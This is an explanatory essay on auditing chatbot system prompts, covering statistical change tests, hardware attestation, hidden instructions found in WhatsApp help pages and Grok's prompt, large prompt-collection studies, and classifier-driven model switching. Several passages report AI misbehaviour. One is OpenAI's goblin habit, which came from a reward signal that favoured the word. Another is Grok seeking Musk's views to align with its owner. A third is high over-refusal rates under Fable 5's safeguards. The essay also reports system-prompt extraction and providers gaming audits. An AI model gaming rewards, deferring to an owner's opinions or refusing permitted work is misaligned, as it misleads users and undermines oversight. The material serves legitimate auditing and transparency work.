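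Kröger and Barkett tried the test on prompts they had written or modified, so they knew the right answers. In one experiment, they added a religious outlook to a short, neutral prompt. In another, they told the model to believe a conspiracy theory but not mention it, then asked only general political questions. In the last, they wrote a version of Grok 4's published prompt with a conservative Christian outlook. Each experiment used five questions.

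| Experiment | Model | Changed prompts detected | False alarms when nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religion | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
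| Grok 4's published prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

Across all experiments, the test missed 10 of 454 changes (2.2%) and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons (2.6%). These are good results for such a cheap method. The Grok result is limited, though, because all 37 detections involve the same altered prompt, which introduces a new worldview, a large change. Kröger and Barkett also supplied the Grok prompt themselves, so they did not test whether the public version of Grok was running the published one.

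That would be harder, because the tester needs the same model as the product, with the same settings and no unknown additions. An API may not provide this, because a company can add text to requests or serve a modified model under the same name. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied a related test to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open Llama models, and found that 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the model Meta had released. If the tester's reference model differs from the product's, the test may find a difference even when the prompts are identical.

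The test also can't show where a difference comes from. Suppose an outsider runs the kitchen shop's rented model with its published core prompt and compares the answers with those of the shop's assistant. Questions about kettle capacity would probably reveal no difference, but questions about refunds would, because the store credit rule is in the tool definition. The published core prompt is still genuine. A difference also may not matter to anyone, since according to Kröger and Barkett, Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt can detectably change the answers.

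An auditor without a reference model can compare a batch of the product's answers from one week with a batch from the next. This detects changes but can't show which batch, if either, came from the published prompt. With a significance threshold of 0.05, a daily test would raise about 18 false alarms a year even if the product never changed. A daily test might also have missed the May 2025 episode, which ordinary users noticed without any statistics, since the strange replies lasted only a few hours.

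A company could try to cheat on such a test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a provider that substitutes another model for only a share of requests, which makes the difference harder to detect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined this tactic and others, including treating questions from known benchmarks differently. The same tactics would work with prompts. A company could use the published prompt whenever a request looked like an audit and another prompt the rest of the time.

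### Proof from the hardware

Cai and colleagues discuss secure hardware, which could provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model's answers. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner can't secretly alter what runs there. The processor can produce an attestation, a signed statement about what it has loaded.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how this could work for a public agency that uses a model to assess grant applications. Before the assessment begins, the processor computes hashes of the software, the model, the scoring rules and the prompt template. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one letter of the file changes the code. The processor combines the hashes and signs the result with a key that traces back to the processor's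 manufacturer. An independent checker then compares the signed result with a list of approved hashes, which the agency signed and placed in a public log when it adopted the policy. The agency can't quietly change the template afterwards, because the new hash wouldn't match the list.

With a chatbot, this would let anyone calculate the hash of a published prompt and compare it with the signed hash. If the company published only the hash, outsiders could tell that the prompt had changed but couldn't read it.

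That design covers what the machine loaded at the start. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) goes further and has the hardware sign each answer together with the system prompt, inputs and model that produced it, so a user could check the prompt behind a particular reply. This matters for a product whose prompt changes from one chat to the next.

A simpler check might have helped xAI itself in May 2025. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a simulation of AI agents from different organisations, software hashes an agent's system prompt before the model runs and stops if the hash doesn't match the approved one. With this check, an employee who edited only the prompt would have stopped the bot from running instead of making it talk about South Africa. But the check runs inside the operator's own software and produces no signed report, so it can't prove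 to the public which prompt is in use.

These are all research designs, and it isn't clear whether any consumer assistant offers users such a proof for its system prompt. Cai and colleagues point to trade-offs between security, speed and providers' willingness to adopt the hardware. Prompts also vary too much for a single hash to cover every user. According to Willison, Grok's prompt in December 2024 began with the user's name, handle and location, so the finished text differed for nearly everyone. A company would have to attest both the template and the program that fills it in.

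A valid signature can also cover too little of the system. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), the hardware measures a safety filter and the program around it, but not the developer's agent, which loads afterwards. Similarly, if xAI had attested only its main prompt file in July 2025, the signature could have been valid for all 16 hours while another part of the software added the old instructions. To rule that out, the proof would have to cover everything the model received, including reminders and tool definitions, and users could check it only if the company disclosed all of that text. Even then, the proof wouldn't show whether the model followed its instructions.

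## What hidden instructions show about companies' interests

Someone who knows exactly what text an assistant received can still be wrong about why the company wrote it. Reports on leaked prompts often jump from a suspicious sentence to a motive. An audit has to establish five things separately:

1. The text exists.
2. The model receives it.
3. It changes the model's answers.
4. The change serves the company.
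5. The company intended that.

Suppose a newspaper finds the kitchen shop's rule about store credit in a leaked file. The shop may have stopped using the rule. Even if a server log shows that the model received it, the assistant might have offered credit without the rule, as many shops do. Testing the assistant with and without the rule could show whether it changes the answer. The rule probably saves the shop money, unless annoyed customers stop buying there. The owner may have copied it from a template without much thought, but only internal messages or testimony could show that.

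### WhatsApp's notes to its support bot

*WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) describes text in the code of WhatsApp's help pages that never appeared on the screen. Dan Saltman's company, Redact, which sells software that deletes people's old posts and messages in bulk, noticed the text on 8 October 2026. Redact then read all 545 pages that the help centre links to and found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them. *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the text sat near an element called HelpContentGalaxyLLMInclude, in which "LLM" stands for large language model.

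One block of hidden text was on the page about deleting a WhatsApp account. Users can do this only in the app, on their main phone and with a working number. For people who have lost the phone or the number, the page displayed a note that WhatsApp deletes deactivated accounts after 30 days and inactive ones generally after 120 days, or 365 in the United States. The hidden text repeated these periods and added: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." The bot was also not to suggest that WhatsApp could delete the account manually, or to recommend using a different phone with an active number.

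Another set of instructions, on the page about reporting and blocking, applied once a user mentioned lawyers, courts or legal action. From then on, the bot could not quote WhatsApp's terms or privacy policy or discuss the company's liability. It also could not cite privacy laws such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, "including when a user raises them directly". It could only refer the user to a qualified legal professional.

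The text almost certainly existed. InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a WIRED article, says that WIRED's journalists found the instructions in archived copies of the pages from 9 October. WhatsApp's spokesperson, Joshua Breckman, told WIRED that the instructions were meant for the company's support chatbot and that a bug, since fixed, had exposed them. Redact still saw both blocks on 15 October, but all 102 had disappeared by the early hours of 18 October.

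WhatsApp's explanation also makes it very likely that the model received the text. The software probably fetched a help page to answer a question and passed the hidden notes to the model along with it. The notes would then be part of the retrieved documents, not the system prompt. But nobody outside the company has published the bot's actual input. The clean-up also doesn't show that WhatsApp withdrew the instructions, because the bug the company described was that the public could see them.

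The notes may have reached other companies' models too. According to Cornelißen (2026, *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen*), Redact found that WhatsApp's server sent them to Google's and Bing's web crawlers. This may have had no effect, since an assistant that follows rules like OpenAI's should treat instructions on a web page as information rather than commands.

It is unknown whether the notes changed the support bot's answers. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) points out that Redact read the instructions but not the bot's replies. A tester could have posed as a locked-out user in fifty fresh chats and counted how often the bot mentioned a regulator. But a count of zero would be hard to interpret, because a bot without the note might not mention regulators either when someone asks about a lost phone. Only WhatsApp can run the proper comparison, which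 is to test the same bot with the note removed.

If the bot did obey, its silence about regulators probably served WhatsApp, since a complaint takes up the company's time and can lead to an investigation. The ban on promising manual deletion is less suspicious. If WhatsApp's staff can't delete accounts manually, the ban protects users from false hope and the company from a promise it can't keep. A tribunal held one company responsible for a refund policy that its customer-service bot had invented, according to *AISPA*, an audit of many companies' prompts (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Still, WhatsApp's privacy policy says that users always have the right to request erasure of their information, and a bot that mentions only the waiting period omits that right.

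Breckman said that WhatsApp wants its support bots to give the best advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". This reasonably explains the block about legal action, since a bot that argues about liability with someone who is threatening to sue could harm both sides. But it doesn't explain the note on account deletion well, because that note applied to people who had lost a phone and might never have mentioned the law. Cornelißen also objects that telling someone a regulator exists isn't legal advice. WhatsApp's own European privacy policy names the Irish Data Protection Commission and mentions the right to complain to it.

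The note's wording makes clear that whoever wrote it didn't want the bot to recommend regulators, but not whether the aim was to reduce complaints. A cautious employee could have applied a rule against legal advice too broadly, and WhatsApp has made nothing public that would distinguish that from a deliberate policy.

Most of the 102 blocks were harmless. They clarified commonly confused terms, matched questions to the right page or described paid plans. One told the bot never to suggest entering a false age, which protects children and keeps WhatsApp out of trouble. A few others resembled the two that made the news. One described waiting as "the ONLY correct answer" for users who had lost their number. Another told the bot to say that WhatsApp handles reports internally, and to give no further steps or timeframes.

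Redact sells deletion tools, so it benefits from headlines about how hard deletion is. That might have influenced which blocks it emphasised, but it can't have affected their wording, which anyone can check in the archived copies. Saltman also says that most of the blocks were harmless. Redact checked 300 Facebook and Instagram help pages, which run on the same system, and found no hidden notes. Those services' bots may have no such instructions, or Meta, which owns all three services, may keep them somewhere the public can't see.

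### A rule that named its beneficiaries

In February 2025, users of Grok noticed a line in its system prompt that told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that Grok had received this instruction and said the company had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out.

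The effect on Grok's answers is less certain. Before the change, Grok had called Musk the biggest purveyor of misinformation in some conversations, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). Babuschkin confirmed that the chatbot had temporarily refused to use the sources in question. When Fortune put users' questions to Grok, apparently after the reversal, it answered that Musk "amplifies disinformation". This sequence is consistent with the instruction having worked while it was in place. But The Decoder notes that Grok's answers varied between conversations, and neither article describes a test that repeatedly asked Grok the same questions with and without the instruction.

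The rule served Musk, who owns xAI, and Trump, his political ally. Whether it served xAI is debatable, because Musk was selling Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking AI" and the discovery undermined that claim.

Babuschkin denied that xAI had intended the change. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't absorbed xAI's culture made it without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that Musk was not involved. The Decoder adds that a review reportedly missed the change before a larger update went live. Both accounts can be true, but Babuschkin's describes an employee who bypassed approval, while The Decoder's describes a failed review. The Independent said it was unclear whether the employee had wanted to stop people from using Grok to embarrass Musk.

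Even if Babuschkin was right, the episode reflects on xAI, because an employee believed that protecting the owner from criticism would help and could act on that belief in the live product. Babuschkin also presented the discovery as proof that open prompts work. The Decoder objects that the same prompt told Grok never to display the prompt. Babuschkin described that instruction as a precaution against the text appearing in answers by accident.

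The same week, xAI made another change that happened to protect Musk. After Grok told users that he and Trump deserved the death penalty, xAI added an instruction not to comment on such questions. Almost any company would do that, whoever the model had named. Because the instruction would apply equally to anyone, it is much weaker evidence of favouritism than one that names the owner.

In April The Decoder asked Grok again who spread the most misinformation on X. Both Grok 2 and Grok 3 now answered that this was hard to determine, even when the question was reworded, and The Decoder inferred a deliberate change. The new answer was convenient for Musk, but the article cites no instruction that would explain it. The cause could have been a new prompt, further training or different search results. The answer is also defensible, since identifying the biggest spreader would take a large study.

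### Lyrics and lawsuits

In September 2026, Anthropic added a long passage on copyright to the published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1. It forbids Claude from reproducing song lyrics, poems or passages from books, even in part. The ban also covers a chorus, a melody spelled out in notes, and a song that a user claims to have written and supplies line by line. After one refusal, Claude must also refuse reworded requests for the rest of the conversation. Lyrics and poems first published before 1929 are allowed, but Claude must rely on its own knowledge of the date.

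Willison doubted the timing was a coincidence. Days earlier, news had broken that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic for training its models on databases of song lyrics.

The text certainly exists, and Willison's skateboarding axolotl makes it very likely that the model knew at least one passage of the new section. Nobody has shown how much the lyrics rule changed the model's behavior. Fable 5 may already have refused most requests for lyrics because of its training, and a before-and-after test would need both models. The rule serves Anthropic's legal interests, since an answer containing a whole song could become evidence in court. But the publishers' complaint is about training, and a prompt can't change what Anthropic has already trained a model on. The rule also serves songwriters, but it disadvantages an amateur who wants help with their own verse and can't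 prove they wrote it.

The case for a motive rests on the dates, which are weaker evidence than they seem. Anthropic publishes a new prompt with each model, so many unrelated changes appear on the same day, and any news from that week will seem to explain some of them. Willison himself suggests another reason for the same section's ban on drawing known characters, namely that Claude may have become good enough at drawing with code for the ban to matter.

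Anthropic was also writing about copyright well before the lawsuit. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) studied prompts they had collected by 11 July 2026. Copyright was already the largest legal subject in the collection, with 3,157 mentions, and Anthropic's prompts contained most of the legal terms. The researchers counted 1,574 words added to legal passages between the recovered prompts for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. That count includes rewritten text, and they warn that differences between recovered prompts may come from how people captured them. Even so, the subject was not new in September. The lawsuit may have prompted Anthropic to strengthen an old policy or to publish one it already had.

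Anthropic's prompt archive offers a better test of Willison's idea that the lawsuit prompted the lyrics rule than the timing of the lawsuit does. If the company added the rule to older models' prompts in the same few days, a release schedule couldn't explain it, and the lawsuit would be a more likely cause. If the rule appeared only in new models' prompts for months, it would look less like an emergency measure. Neither result would show what Anthropic's lawyers advised.

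### What large collections contain

Famous lines from system prompts are a poor sample of what companies write, because people share the lines that shock them. Three studies from 2026 covered whole prompts instead.

Patsakis and colleagues merged four public collections into 407 files from 62 companies. All but 31 of the files were leaked or reconstructed. A simple program split the files into paragraphs and sorted them by vocabulary. Text about tools and procedures made up 58% of the words, formatting and style 12%, safety policy 5% and legal matters 2%. The sorting was rough. In a check of 48 paragraphs, the program sorted 35 correctly, including only four of the six about tools and four of the six about safety.

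The researchers also counted lines with emphatic wording such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL". A line could fall under more than one subject.

| Subject of the emphatic line | Lines |
|---|---|
| Using tools | 639 |
| Editing files and code safely | 478 |
| Formatting and style | 468 |
| Memory and context | 256 |
| Accuracy | 229 |
| Copyright | 121 |
| Identity and persona | 111 |
| Keeping the instructions secret, self-protection | 76 |
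| Harmful content | 56 |

The counts don't show that companies worry twice as much about copyright as about harm to people. The collection contains many versions of the same products, so a rule that appears in ten versions counts ten times. Training also prevents many harmful answers without any text in the prompt. Patsakis and colleagues conclude that prompts resemble configuration files more than statements of values, which fairly describes most of the text in the collection.

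They found a different balance in the prompts that Anthropic publishes. For five Claude models, they compared the published prompt with a recovered one. Safety policy made up 34.5% of the published text on average, but only 8.9% of the recovered text, so safety looks far more prominent to someone reading Anthropic's site. The share is smaller in the recovered prompts because their tool instructions are so long, not because the company removed safety rules. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the recovered ones 20,215, so the averages imply roughly 1,060 words on safety in the former and 1,800 in the latter.

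*Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) avoids doubtful leaks but has a smaller sample. It started from 41 prompts that companies had released or that the researchers could verify in open-source projects. Seventeen came from Microsoft's Azure Foundry, nine from Anthropic and four from xAI. The researchers read them line by line and grouped the instructions into seven themes, including identity, values, control of behaviour and communication style. Because companies choose what they release, this sample is the least likely to contain anything embarrassing.

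The AISPA audit comes closest to examining whose interests the instructions serve. Lin and colleagues took prompts for 88 commercial products from six public collections and judged individual instructions on eight subjects, such as truthfulness, privacy and manipulation. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed labels, six trained people checked them, and three experts made the final decisions. An instruction counted as "problematic" only if all three experts agreed. In a trial on 20 passages, the six checkers' labels agreed 93% of the time.

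The abstract gives a figure of 3,249 instructions, but the results cover 2,420 labels on 1,818 passages. Of these labels, 2,346 were protective and only 74 were problematic, but 34 of the 88 products (39%) had at least one problematic label. Nearly every product had some protective instruction, and 21 had at least one on each of the eight subjects.

That 39% includes instructions that some users may want, so it does not mean that two in five companies set their assistants against their customers for profit. The most common problem, a lack of user control, appeared in 18% of products and often involved agents that carried out planned actions without asking first, which a programmer may want. Other problematic instructions permitted offensive content, which some users seek out.

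The audit may also have missed commercial instructions, because Lin and colleagues excluded "core logic", meaning instructions that a product couldn't work without. If a shopping assistant's main task is to recommend whatever its owner wants to sell, an auditor could treat that instruction as core logic and leave it out, even though it affects what customers spend more than any rule about tone does.

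Anthropic ranked best, with an average of 62.3 protective labels and 0.1 problematic ones per product. Venice, a company that promotes uncensored AI, averaged 2.0 protective and 3.0 problematic. These are totals, so longer prompts can collect more labels. Between 2024 and 2025, the average number of protective labels rose from 15.0 to 38.4, but the average prompt also grew from about 9,000 characters to over 30,000, so protective labels per thousand characters fell from about 1.7 to 1.3. Anthropic's model also made the first selection of passages, including those from Anthropic's own prompts. Human reviewers could overrule it and add what it had missed, but a second company's model would have been a useful check.

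A clean score also covers only the text the auditors had. They found no problematic instructions in the prompt for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That same month, Grok's reply bot on X followed old instructions that were missing from xAI's public files.

### Advertising and competitors

Neither of the two larger studies has a category for advertising, product promotion or rivals, so their counts don't measure how common such instructions are. Experiments show that these instructions can change a model's answers. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations, using twelve models. The models' recommendations could favour a sponsored product, but a user's request of about thirty tokens removed the effect in all twelve. The paper treats harmful sponsored products as an exception that may need regulation, since teaching users to ask better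 questions doesn't help there. These were researchers' tests, not prompts from real products, so they don't show that any company has used such instructions.

Known instructions about a company's own products are mostly milder. Anthropic begins Claude's core prompt with facts about its products, and some of WhatsApp's hidden blocks described its paid plans. A company can hardly run a support service without such text. The text would become advertising if the assistant recommended a paid plan to someone who didn't need one, and a tester would have to check the assistant's answers for that.

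Rules about competitors seem to be routine. Cornelißen says developers of support bots quickly write bans on naming competitors, giving legal advice and making promises, and considers these bans sensible. The kitchen shop's published prompt has no line about competitors, but it limits the assistant to the shop's own orders and products, so a customer who asks whether another shop sells the same kettle for less will get no help. The same sentence keeps the bot on topic and keeps customers from comparing prices, so readers can't tell from the text alone which the owner intended.

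### Keeping people talking

Instructions to prolong conversations are easier to find. Lin and colleagues quote one prompt, written in the assistant's voice, that describes steering the conversation in a new direction unasked and includes the line "I never close a conversation with my answer." They labelled it problematic. Another prompt describes the assistant as a friend and a good listener and has the instruction "Never end or suggest ending the conversation." They placed this one among 29 borderline passages from 15 products.

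The immediate purpose of these lines is unusually clear, but the rest of the audit has not been done. Lin and colleagues took the texts from collections of leaked and published prompts. They asked the collectors about their methods and compared copies from different sources, which makes forgery less likely, but they did not test whether users stayed longer.

Whether longer conversations serve the company depends on how it earns money. An ad-funded service gains from each extra minute. A company that charges a fixed monthly fee pays for the computing behind every reply, so a very talkative subscriber may cost it money, unless the habit keeps them from cancelling. For people who use a companion app because they want company, the instruction to prolong conversations may be part of the product, though it could also harm lonely users the most.

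By contrast, Anthropic's Fable 5 prompt had a rule against encouraging people to keep talking. The same passage instructed Claude not to foster over-reliance and to remember that people sometimes need other sources of support. If the rule worked, it protected vulnerable users but reduced the time people spent with the product. Anthropic removed the rule with Fable 5.1.

Breunig offers two guesses about the deletion, and says he would love to see the data. In the best case, the rule had made Claude end conversations abruptly when it shouldn't have, which would suggest that Anthropic removed it for users' sake. In the worst case, people had used Claude less and cancelled more often, so Anthropic was protecting its own interests. The deletion alone doesn't show which guess is right. Anthropic may also have thought training had made the rule unnecessary.

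In the same update, Anthropic added a rule for questions about illegal drugs. Claude should explain dangerous interactions, signs of an overdose and when to get help. It must not give doses, but it can refer the person to three independent websites that advise drug users on safety. The rule probably brings Anthropic no business and may attract criticism. But it also keeps Claude from giving dosing advice that could lead to a lawsuit, so the user's interest and the company's partly coincide.

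## Behaviour that no prompt contains

Anthropic wrote a forerunner of its rule about illegal drugs for Claude Fable 5's prompt, to correct a habit the model had picked up in training. Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that the model tended to give specific guidance on using illegal substances if it judged that the person would take them anyway. Before the launch in June, the company added instructions to withhold doses, timing and drug combinations, and the model's answers on claude.ai improved significantly. Someone who reads only the instructions has to guess at the habit. Most habits never need an instruction, so even a complete and accurate copy of an assistant's prompt would leave much of the assistant's behaviour unexplained.

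### A document that Claude had learned

On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, Richard Weiss tried to extract its system prompt. Willison (2025) writes in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* that Weiss was used to Claude models inventing sections at the start of their prompts, and a section called "soul_overview" at first looked like another invention. But when he regenerated the reply ten times, the text stayed the same apart from one dropped parenthesis. The document was about 14,000 tokens long and described the values and character that Anthropic wanted Claude to have.

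The text came from a real document that wasn't in the system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed in early December that the company had trained Claude on the document, including in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples of the text it should produce. She said the recovered versions were mostly faithful but not always completely accurate.

Weiss's text would have scored very well for consistency. Agreement between attempts was good evidence that the document existed, but not of where the model had got it. Anthropic would have to train the model again to change Claude's character, but someone who mistook the text for part of the prompt would have concluded that Anthropic sends Claude 14,000 tokens about character with every message and could change that character overnight by deleting them.

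Anthropic published the full document, now called a constitution, in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) puts it at more than 35,000 tokens, over ten times the length of the published Opus 4.5 prompt. The document is also two and a half times as long as the text Weiss recovered, but some of that difference may come from later revisions, since Askell had said that Anthropic was still working on it. Only a comparison with the version used to train Opus 4.5 would show how much Weiss recovered.

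Parts of the document read like a system prompt. It covers confidential instructions and advises Claude to be sceptical when an automated message claims special permissions, and to watch for prompt injection. Willison suggested that this could help explain why Opus 4.5 resisted such attacks better than other models. To test that idea, Anthropic would have to train a second model without the passage. A shop that uses Claude with a two-line prompt still gets all the values in the document, whether or not the owner has read them.

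### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

Anthropic wrote its document deliberately, but Grok 4's tendency to look up Elon Musk's opinions may not have come from any text. In July 2025 Willison asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The steps shown on his screen included a search of X for posts by Musk that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. Grok then answered "Israel".

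Grok 4 disclosed its system prompt readily, and the recovered text had no instruction to consult Musk. For controversial questions, xAI had told it to look for sources that represented all sides.

Willison thought the behaviour was probably unintended. The prompt stated that xAI had built the model, and the training data presumably included the fact that Musk owned xAI, so a request for the model's own opinion may have led it to look for his. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, the model no longer searched for Musk's views. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later. It said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company.

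Two less innocent explanations are that xAI rewarded Grok in training for agreeing with Musk, or that its software added an instruction that the extraction missed. The second is plausible because unpublished instructions had reached Grok's reply bot on X that same week. But an instruction to follow Musk on Israel would probably have affected the answers to both of Willison's questions, so his result favours the identity explanation. His result is weaker evidence against biased training, because a model could learn to copy Musk only when asked for its own view.

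xAI responded by adding a line to the prompt that told Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. That line doesn't reveal the cause either. An instruction can suppress a habit whatever produced it.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI has published an unusually full history of one such instruction, the Codex rule against mentioning goblins and other creatures. The rule came with no explanation. According to Futurism's *Creature Feature*, Nik Pash, who works on Codex, confirmed that GPT-5.5's tendency to mention goblins was one of the reasons for it. After the press took an interest, OpenAI explained the rest in *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

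The habit began with a ChatGPT setting that let users choose a "Nerdy" personality. In its system prompt, OpenAI told the model to be a playful, wise mentor who undercuts pretension and enjoys the strangeness of the world. The passages OpenAI quotes don't mention goblins. But OpenAI taught its models this style with a reward signal, a score that training pushes a model to increase. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

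After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The rise was even bigger with GPT-5.4. By then the Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. On those figures, goblins turned up about 78 times as often in Nerdy responses as in the others.

A third of the mentions came from users without the Nerdy setting, so they can't all be due to its prompt or to the people who choose it, who may ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The rate rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, although OpenAI had applied the reward only to answers with the prompt. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5. Companies reuse some of a model's answers as training material,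 so a rewarded quirk can spread through them.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 Thinking began mentioning creatures less often. GPT-5.5 never had the setting, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI then added the rule to Codex. It also published a command that starts Codex without the rule, so users can see how the model would otherwise write.

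Only OpenAI has most of this data, and it doesn't report training a model without the faulty reward, which would be the most direct test. But its explanation accounts for the rise in GPT-5.5, which the Nerdy prompt can't. The case also shows the risk of inferring motives from prompts. OpenAI had published the exact wording of the goblin rule, but outsiders couldn't have worked out from it that the rule was meant to correct behaviour left over from a personality setting the company had already withdrawn.

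### When a different model answers

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, as do their successors. They differ in the safeguards around Fable, which include classifiers that can pass a request to another model. The two can therefore respond differently to the same question despite identical training.

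At the June launch, the subjects that triggered a switch to Claude Opus 4.8 included cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic said the safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It had made them strict so that it could release the model sooner, and warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

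An average can hide large differences between users. Suppose 40 of 1,000 sessions (4%) involve a switch. If biologists account for 50 of the 1,000 sessions and 30 of the 40 with a switch, then 60% of their sessions involve a switch, compared with about 1% of everyone else's. The real gap may have been wide at launch, because Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus.

Independent testers ran into the same problem. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. It published one set of scores that included Opus's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It flagged science questions and switched to Opus mid-task. The software recorded this in a separate log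 and not in the response, so a tester who didn't check the log would have attributed Opus's work to Fable.

What people are told depends on how they reach the model:

| Route | What happens to a flagged request | What the user or developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps | Opus answers | A notice names the model |
| API, default setting | Nobody answers | The response gives a reason and a category |
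| API, with automatic switching turned on | Another model answers | The response data record the switch |
| Some other Claude interfaces | Opus answers, and customers can't turn this off | The software records an event |

In the API rows, the information goes to the developer rather than the person typing. If the kitchen shop turned on automatic switching and its programmer never displayed the record, a customer could get an answer from a different model without knowing it.

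Anthropic can also adjust the classifiers without changing the prompt. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% but still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports the same 85% reduction for medical and biology questions at the September launch of Fable 5.1, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. Axios may be describing the August change again, since two separate cuts of 85% would have removed almost 98% of the original blocks.

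With Claude Opus 5, something other than the user's question can trigger the switch. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a small detector monitors the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model for judgment. The check covers memory, files, search results and connected tools as well as the user's words. Someone who asks for a summary of a harmless-looking file could therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8 because of a paragraph in it they haven't read. Biology questions don't cause a switch on Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less dangerous in that field than Fable 5.

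### The hidden limit on AI research

The safeguards that Anthropic at first hid from Fable 5's users covered what it called frontier LLM development, such as designing AI chips and building the software that trains large models. Anthropic worried about speeding up other companies' work on powerful AI. It disclosed the safeguards in a paragraph of the 319-page system card when the model came out on 9 June.

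*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) drew attention to the paragraph the same day. Jonathon Ready runs a small travel app and trains his own model to rank its search results. He argued that ordinary companies now do work that only AI labs did a few years ago, and that Anthropic had not clearly distinguished the two. If Claude gave him bad advice on such a project, he couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden restriction had taken effect.

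Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to a passage quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). On these figures, the effect would be small overall but could be large for the organisations concerned. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations with average usage, the limit would affect about 30% of their requests. The share would be lower if they used Claude more than average.

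Many researchers objected, including some who usually side with Anthropic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the secrecy "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while weakening it for others. Howard's objection would apply even if Anthropic had disclosed the limit. Anthropic had a commercial reason for the limit as well as a safety argument, since its terms already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude. We can't tell from the policy alone which mattered more.

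Within two days Anthropic had apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly switch to Opus 4.8, as those on cybersecurity and biology do. Its explanation, quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), was partly technical. People can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it, so making one robust takes time, while a hidden safeguard can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. Anthropic now called its choice of a hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and told Fortune that users might see more false alarms while it refined the visible version. Willison welcomed the visible switch but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction.

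By November the limit seems to have changed form again, from a classifier to a limit inside the model. Anthropic had held back Fable 5.2 in training, and the Opus 5 prompt no longer listed research on language models among Fable's safeguards. If so, users will no longer see a notice, because no request is being switched, and they will have to know about the announcement to learn of the limit.

### Testing what an instruction does

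Nobody outside Anthropic could measure the original limit on AI research, because they couldn't turn it off and compare the answers. An instruction is easier to test, at least for someone who controls the prompt. They can run the same model on the same questions under the same settings, with and without the instruction. A model's answers vary between runs, so each version of the prompt needs many runs in fresh conversations. The person who sorts the answers shouldn't know which version produced them.

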